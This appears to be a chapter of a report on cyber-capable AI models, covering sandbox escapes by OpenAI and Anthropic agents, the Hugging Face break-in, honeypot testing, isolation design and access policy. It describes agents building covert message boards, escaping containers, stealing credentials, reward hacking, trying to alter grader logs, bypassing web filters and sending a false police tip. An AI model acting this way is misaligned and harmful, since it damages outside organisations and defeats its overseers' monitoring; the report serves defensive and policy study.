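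Anthropic's models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model compromised systems at three organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* says the prompt didn't clearly specify which machines were out of bounds.

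Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were searching for the hidden text specified in their task, and they misidentified the environment they were in. A working firewall would have stopped them whether or not they had identified it correctly.

These failures were rare. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got internet access, and *Open Magazine* counts six runs with a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Those six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic later did a much larger search and raised the number of incidents to four, all in the same partner's tests.

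### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI enforced its boundary in the network, but two of its models found a way through while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off the usual classifiers to measure the models' full ability. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage.

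The agents had no direct internet connection. They got the software packages they needed from an internal server running Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could download them.

The first signs of trouble came in May, during training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that couldn't get a file it needed and left a note on the package server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time.

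On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then found the unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the server and removed the password the agents had shared. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

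Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, reading a public bug tracker. They also rebuilt the message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. The next day, an agent took over the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package server instead, using a previously unknown flaw.

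Several agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there and posted them on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own credentials, and it worked. Another agent then ran commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, agents went from one compromised process to administrator access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and private files from the CyberGym benchmark.

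Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its detection system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the attack. When the company disclosed the incident on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's agents were still attacking, now inside the company, and on 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Just over an hour later, agents broke out of a container using a published Linux exploit that they had adapted to their host machine. That day's first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that both companies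 were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, 24 days after the earlier alert that its on-call staff had let pass.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. Access to that programme might have helped the responders when commercial models blocked their requests.

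### The harm and its causes

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that seeing no bulk copying in the logs Hugging Face examined doesn't prove that no other data left its systems. OpenAI's later report describes more extensive access than the first disclosures did, including credentials for Hugging Face's private network and staff messaging.

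OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read information in the remaining two.

The agents did all this to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. But it was cheating, and OpenAI found that training had encouraged this. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by studying its output. Instead, it broke into where the program was stored, copied it and earned a reward.

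No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

This is a problem for exploitability testing because most suspected flaws can't be exploited. In the earlier triage example, a team that asked an agent to exploit all 1,000 findings would have given it 900 impossible tasks. Giving the agent more time makes a failed attempt better evidence that a finding is harmless, but it also gives the agent longer to look for a way around the task. A team can reduce this risk by telling the agent that "not exploitable here" is an acceptable answer, and by stopping the test if there is any activity outside the target.

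The incident also shows why agents shouldn't have access to the logs. Some models tried to erase or alter their records so that the automatic grader wouldn't detect the cheating. In the cases OpenAI found, the attempts didn't change the logs that its graders and monitors used.

### Anthropic's October report

A model that has permission to browse the web can cause trouble without escaping from anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

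- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool it used to open web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false homicide tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

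Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the July break-ins. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

A shortened link redirects to another address, so a filter that checks only the first address may let the agent reach a forbidden site. In the printing company's test, the firewall should therefore check every connection the agent's machine makes.

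### What the two companies changed

OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and has added measures to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff had let the run continue on 27 June, but OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

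OpenAI says its new reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what the agents had done, and the monitor might not catch a different kind of escape.

The first round of changes didn't prevent another lapse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks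 meant to be isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself, but they suggest that a boundary needs repeated testing against each new model.

Anthropic also suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside resources, though models had exploited several configuration mistakes.

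Anthropic's testing partners must now verify isolation before every evaluation and keep cyber tests offline by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further after the October findings and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

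### The ExploitGym Honeypot test

Better boundaries limit the damage when a model goes out of scope, but a security team also wants to know how often it will try. OpenAI measures this with ExploitGym Honeypot, a test that surrounds a hard assignment with tempting services outside the scope.

Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited such a service in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to stay in scope, did so in 0.07%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0%.

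A rate of 0.07% would mean about 70 unauthorised break-ins in 100,000 runs, compared with about 5,500 at the older model's rate. Large developers run tests on this scale; Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 runs. A security team that made only 1,000 runs would still have about an even chance of at least one break-in, if the runs were independent and each had the same 0.07% chance of one.

Astra could still go out of scope despite its 0% rate. A rate of 0.07% could be a single failure in about 1,430 runs. If Astra had no failures in that many runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, so the two GPT-6 models may be equally reliable.

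After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding program that OpenAI uses in its products. A similar reduction would bring GPT-5.6-Cyber's 5.51% down to about 0.06%, roughly what GPT-6 Cyber achieved without safety instructions. These preliminary experiments changed the prompt and the program together, so they don't show how much the prompt's safety instructions contributed.

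The Honeypot result would also be less reassuring if the model recognised the test. A very hard task surrounded by easy targets may look like a trap, especially to a model that has seen similar setups in training. Suppose GPT-6 Cyber recognised the test in 90% of runs and always behaved well in those. Its failure rate in the other 10% would be 0.7%. If it failed at that rate on real systems, 100,000 runs would produce about 700 break-ins instead of 70.

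Models can also become less careful when they suspect they are being tested. The models in Irregular's tests attacked real companies because they thought everything around them was simulated. So a model might avoid an obvious decoy in the Honeypot but still attack a real server it mistakes for part of an exercise.

### How much isolation is enough?

The strictest option is an air gap, which physically isolates the test machines from every other network. The July incident is a strong argument for it. OpenAI allowed its agents to use one apparently harmless service, and they found several previously unknown flaws in it. Removing the connection guards against such flaws without anyone having to discover and patch them first.

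The AI Security Institute left internet access on to make the test realistic. Someone attacking the printing company could download tools, read about the parser and rent a server to receive stolen data. A model that can't do these things may fail where a real attacker would succeed, and the company could wrongly conclude that it is safe. An air-gapped test also can't include services that the company uses but can't copy, such as an outside login provider. Isolation also slows the work, which OpenAI accepted when it tightened its controls in July.

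An air gap would also rule out restricted models, because OpenAI and Anthropic run them on their own or their cloud partners' computers. A team that required an air gap would have to use an open-weight model, which would probably be weaker at writing exploits. With a restricted model, the practical choice is to isolate the machines that run its commands and allow only the connection to the provider.

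That kind of isolation takes away little realism when the team is reproducing a known flaw, because it can download the advisory, source code and old packages before the run starts. Red teaming a whole company is harder offline, though the team can imitate part of the internet with stored web pages and a dummy server that collects "stolen" data. If the agent needs live access, the team can allow a short list of addresses and have someone watch the traffic. The AI Security Institute contained its July incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, but by then the evaluation had been running for three days.

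## What are the risks of granting access, and of withholding it?

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to vetted organisations, a few outsiders began using it. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) gives the main details. The group used a private channel on the chat service Discord to gather information about unreleased AI models. It guessed Mythos Preview's web address from the way Anthropic had named its other models, apparently with help from someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

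Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report that a group had accessed its Mythos model through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. That was luck, since Anthropic had not vetted anyone in the group.

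This is the best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model. The evidence for most other dangers comes from ordinary AI accounts or from exploits that people wrote without AI.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and weak partners

A dishonest employee of an approved company can run the model against someone else's systems from her own account, or sell what it finds. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the first 40 or so companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

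A rough calculation supports him. Suppose each user has a 1 in 3,000 chance of misusing or leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. A red team with 75 users, the most that Anthropic's Red Team Access allows, would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one incident that year. Across forty such teams, with 3,000 users in total, the chance would be about 63%. A cap on seats limits the risk from each customer, but the risk to the whole programme depends on the total number of users.

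Background checks may lower the chance that any one person misuses the model, and individual accounts with logs make misuse easier to trace. An employer can add a stronger control by requiring a second person to approve every new target.

Lindner went further and said that if a Discord group had got in, China had too. This is a guess, because the group's success shows only that others could have got in.

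An outsider can also take over an honest user's account. Malicious programs called infostealers copy saved passwords and browser cookies from infected computers. The website Infostealers presents data from the security company Hudson Rock on over 30,000 OpenAI-related corporate credentials stolen this way. Hudson Rock sells this kind of intelligence, and most of the credentials may have nothing to do with restricted models.

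The same site shows stolen session cookies for Claude. A session cookie lets a website remember that someone has signed in, so a thief who copies one may be able to skip the sign-in, including the hardware key. The key is still worth having because it protects against fake login pages, but a company also needs to keep the user's computer free of malware and sessions short. OpenAI's rule about approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber helps with this too.

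The Discord group benefited from a supplier's weak security as well as from an insider. The Next Web describes a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the supplier's. A hard-to-guess address is poor protection for a model. Every supplier with access needs to pass the same sign-in checks as the developer's own staff.

*Asymmetry by Design*, a June 2025 report on how to give defenders better AI than attackers, warned that defenders with access to the most dangerous models would become valuable targets themselves.

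### Leaked exploits and misplaced trust

Attackers don't need the model if they can steal what it has produced. A thief who copied the 948 exploits from OpenAI's Linux run would get the results of $1.2 million in spending without sending any requests that a classifier could block.

In the best-known leak of this kind, which did not involve AI, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry worm used one of them, EternalBlue, to infect over 200,000 computers. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

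A leak on that scale is still hypothetical for restricted models. A team can reduce the danger by encrypting its exploits, storing them away from the test machines and deleting them after the retest. Reporting flaws quickly also helps, because a stolen list of flaws becomes less useful as people install fixes.

A company can also harm itself by trusting a test too much. If the tester reports that a restricted model couldn't exploit the caption flaw, the printing company's managers may postpone the patch, which leaves them worse off than if they hadn't run the test. They may also find it harder to doubt a result from a famous and expensive model. They should install any available patch, whatever the test found.

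### What an identity check can't establish

An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it now, what they intend to do, or whether the target's owner has agreed to the testing.

The trade in ordinary Claude accounts shows how wide the first gap can be. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which middlemen resell access to Anthropic's models to Chinese developers for as little as 10% of the official price. It cites a February 2026 report by Anthropic that a single network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later began asking some users for photo identification and a live selfie. According to Tom's Hardware, the sellers responded by recruiting people in lower-income countries to complete the checks in person. The document is then genuine and the face matches, but someone else uses the account.

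Approval for a red team requires much more than a passport and a selfie. But independent bug hunters can apply for Defense Access as individuals, using similar identity evidence to a passport and a selfie. Buyers of resold access also take a risk, since many of the 17 resale services that researchers at Germany's CISPA centre audited supplied a different model from the one they advertised.

A user's intent is harder to check than their identity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations. The hackers had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, which is much the same as what an honest tester would have said.

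Even an honest tester with a genuine contract may be wrong about who owns a system. The printing company can authorise an attack on its own website, but the server may belong to a hosting firm. An AI company could ask the tester to place a code on the target site, as issuers of website security certificates sometimes do. That would prove control of the site but not permission, because an intruder who had already broken in could place the code too. This check also wouldn't work for a phone or a closed factory network.

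Identity checks are still useful, mainly because they make it possible to ban or prosecute a real person later. To catch misuse as it happens, the provider has to monitor what approved users do.

### What attackers do while defenders wait

Withholding a model from defenders does the most harm if attackers already have something similar. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use strong AI that they stole, built or downloaded, while restrictions keep comparable tools from their targets.

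Attackers certainly use AI, but there is much less evidence about how much it helps them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the 2025 espionage campaign, which it describes as almost entirely carried out by AI. It adds that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a large government cyber business, and it urges the United States to speed up both attack and defence. Unlike the other two cases, the Hugging Face break-in isn't evidence about attackers, because the agents involved were taking OpenAI's test.

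None of these cases involved attackers using a restricted model. The 2025 campaign used a product that any customer could buy. Garrity found that the number of CVEs exploited within a month of publication was almost unchanged in the first half of 2026. An AI-driven rise in attacks may show up later, or it may consist mostly of intrusions that rely on stolen passwords, which these figures don't count.

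The other risk of withholding access is that flaws go unfound. In April, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Without access, some of those flaws would have stayed in the browser longer. It's hard to say how many, because Mozilla was also getting good reports from a general-access model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Defenders can lose access to a model suddenly, as happened in June. Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a government order that cited national security, as *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported on 13 June. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still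 have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). About two weeks later, the government again authorised limited access to Mythos 5, according to *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Nobody has a good way to count the flaws that defenders might have found in that time.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Attackers who can't get a restricted model can download an open-weight one, so how long restriction delays them depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matched each open-weight model with the closed model whose results were most similar, then compared their release dates. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models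 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on an index of cyber tests and falls at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range.

The July tests could not show whether open-weight developers would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. On 8 December the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) answered much of that question. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

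| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
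| AI Security Institute, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small simulated company network called Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. There were too few attempts to show which model is better, but the results suggest that the two are similarly capable. Neither completed the attack on another network, Zero Energy, and none of the networks had human defenders.

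Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's cyber tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Older open-weight models were cheap too. In July, the institute estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind at writing exploits than at attacking weak networks. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on ExploitBench. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models averaged 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar weakness. The model showed relevant skill in searching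 for vulnerabilities, but its work in those tests never led to a validated security impact. K3.1 Pro may have improved at writing exploits, but the December network tests don't show whether it has.

The delay for attackers can also differ from the gap in release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the lag between models from the time an attacker needs to switch to a substitute, and from the date of an attack or fix. A criminal group may need months to install a new model, connect it to its tools and learn to use it, while a group with a stolen account could start the same day.

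### The head-start argument

The usual case for restricting a model is that defenders get a head start. It depends on three claims:

1. The restricted model is well ahead of anything attackers can use.
2. Defenders can find flaws and get them fixed during the lead.
3. Attackers can't get equal capability sooner, for instance by theft.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-5.5. The model did almost as well as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports. By mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview was ahead again, according to Shah's *Anthropic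 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 18 months was far too long for its closest competitor, OpenAI. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and kept the less restricted versions for vetted defenders, so attackers did not get the same access. For models that anyone can download and use without safeguards, the estimate looks about right. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks.

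New closed models also renew the lead over open-weight ones. In AI Security Institute tests from 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy, but Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

However, any customer can use GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, with only the models' safeguards to stop misuse. Defenders could have almost no lead over someone who finds a way around those safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, though Anthropic's next classifier stopped nearly all such attempts.

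Whether defenders can use the lead depends on the product. Suppose a team takes 30 days to find and confirm a flaw, the maintainer takes 90 days to release a fix (a common limit in coordinated disclosure), and customers take 43 days to install it, the median in Verizon's figures. The total of 163 days, a little over five months, is shorter than a seven-month lead but longer than a four-month one. Because 43 days is a median, about half the fixes would take longer to install.

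Firefox users can get fixes much sooner because the browser updates itself on most computers, and Mozilla had patched its 271 flaws by 21 April. A factory controller that stops only once a year will take far longer to update. Attackers can also learn from each published fix where the flaw was, so finding many flaws at once can increase the risk to organisations that patch slowly.

The claim that attackers can't get equal capability sooner was false for the Discord group from the first day. It may still have been true for nearly everyone else. Foreign intelligence services are the most likely exception because they have the skill and money to steal access, and they would be unlikely to reveal it by demonstrating it to Bloomberg.

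Many attackers don't need equal capability, though. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The British and American institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. If the printing company's network is small and weakly defended, its head start was over by July, but a browser maker worried about new exploits may still have one.

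*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that restrictions gain time, but mainly against particular exploit chains in particular products. Its experiment suggests that the program around a model can matter as much as the model itself. The model found all nine flaws when an elaborate program guided it and none when it worked alone.

One could read this as support for restriction, because building that program took months of expert work that an ordinary criminal could not do without a top model. The paper replies that policy on offensive AI is aimed at states and organised crime, which can build such programs, and that anyone can use one after its creators publish it. This is convincing for spies but less so for the many small criminals who buy their tools, because they have to wait until someone packages the program.

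### How wide should access be?

Researchers had worked on this question before Mythos existed. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* credits Shevlane and others with the idea of structured access, in which people use a dangerous model only through an interface that its owner can monitor and restrict. *Asymmetry by Design* adds that preventing misuse is only half the job. It defines differential access as shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber skills so that defenders gain an advantage, and it sets out three approaches:

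- "Promote access" suits lower-risk models. The developer opens them to everyone, or actively encourages defenders to adopt them.
- "Manage access" suits medium-risk models. The developer gives trusted users more than the public gets. A security researcher might get help with a proof of concept, for example, but not with a detailed plan to attack a named target.
- "Deny by default" is for models that could give a poorly resourced hacker the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get access, and the developer looks for other ways to share the benefits.

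To choose between them, the developer rates the model from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The rating is the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The developer then considers how well each defender could protect and use the model, and how many other people that defender's work protects. A browser maker does well on both counts. A water company may be just as important but have nobody to run the model.

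The report allows safeguards to lower a model's effective rating, which complicates the scheme. Anyone can use GPT-6 Astra with full safeguards, even though OpenAI rates the model "Critical", which seems to warrant "deny by default". Whether this is reasonable depends on how often people get around the safeguards.

Anthropic began with narrow access, choosing partners responsible for critical software, whose fixes would protect millions of others. Around the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had urged Anthropic not to broaden access to Mythos, according to Axios. Narrow access limits the number of possible leaks and works best when the flaws are in a few widely used products. It does little for code that only one company uses, such as the printing company's own order system.

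OpenAI favoured wide access for verified defenders, at least until GPT-6 Cyber. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* also prefers this middle course, combined with monitoring and help for open-source projects. It notes that outsiders can't reproduce the results of a fully closed programme. However, wider access gives attackers more accounts to steal and more people to bribe, and it relies more heavily on identity checks, which have gaps.

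Output-only access lets organisations benefit from a model without using it themselves. *Asymmetry by Design* describes one such scheme, "nation-state attack emulation as a service", in which a government or developer keeps a very capable system to itself and uses it to attack other organisations at their request. The printing company could get a first-class test this way without having its staff vetted. Claude Security and OpenAI's partner firms are milder versions of this arrangement.

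This looks like the best option for most small companies, but it shifts some of the risk to the operator. The operator would hold a list of unfixed flaws in all its clients' systems, which would attract thieves. It would also have to decide which client's systems to test first.

Government approval has some advantages over a company's own vetting. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for someone else, and officials, unlike private firms, are accountable to voters. The main drawback is that one government can cut off defenders in allied countries, as the United States did with the June suspension. According to Martin, the order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls. Governments that hack also have a conflict of interest, because a spy agency may be using the flaw that a defender wants to fix.

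Such orders give other countries a reason to want models they control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, describes the gap between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks as "real but narrowing". An agency like ENISA could keep an open-weight model as a backup in case it loses access to Mythos, even if it prefers Mythos.

Supporters of open release point out that nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says defenders can inspect it, adapt it and run it on their own machines, which speeds up their response and makes them less dependent on a few providers. Hugging Face's responders did this in July.

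The strongest objection is that a developer can't undo the decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people who already have copies can keep using them. If someone finds a dangerous weakness in the safeguards, the developer can't make every user install a fix. One company's release also weakens everyone else's restrictions. Since November, withholding Mythos 5 from would-be attackers of weak company networks has achieved much less than it did in June.

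### Marketing and power

Some critics think warnings about the danger are partly a sales pitch. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Describing a model as too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, and limited supply can make customers want it more. Epoch AI reports another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe.

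Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and OpenAI has since restricted GPT-6 Cyber for similar reasons. That no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence, because the public version had strict safeguards. Mozilla's patches and the AI Security Institute's tests, however, are good evidence that Mythos Preview's abilities were real. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but that has no bearing on whether the restriction was justified.

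The objection that restricting access concentrates power is harder to dismiss. Project Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. There was a good security reason to choose these companies, since they maintain software that billions of people use. But they also got months of use from a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy.

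*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that open weights rule out abuse by gatekeepers but also let anyone use the model for any purpose. Publishing the criteria for access and letting someone independent hear appeals would be a less drastic remedy. Anthropic now publishes detailed criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply, but it reviews those applications itself.
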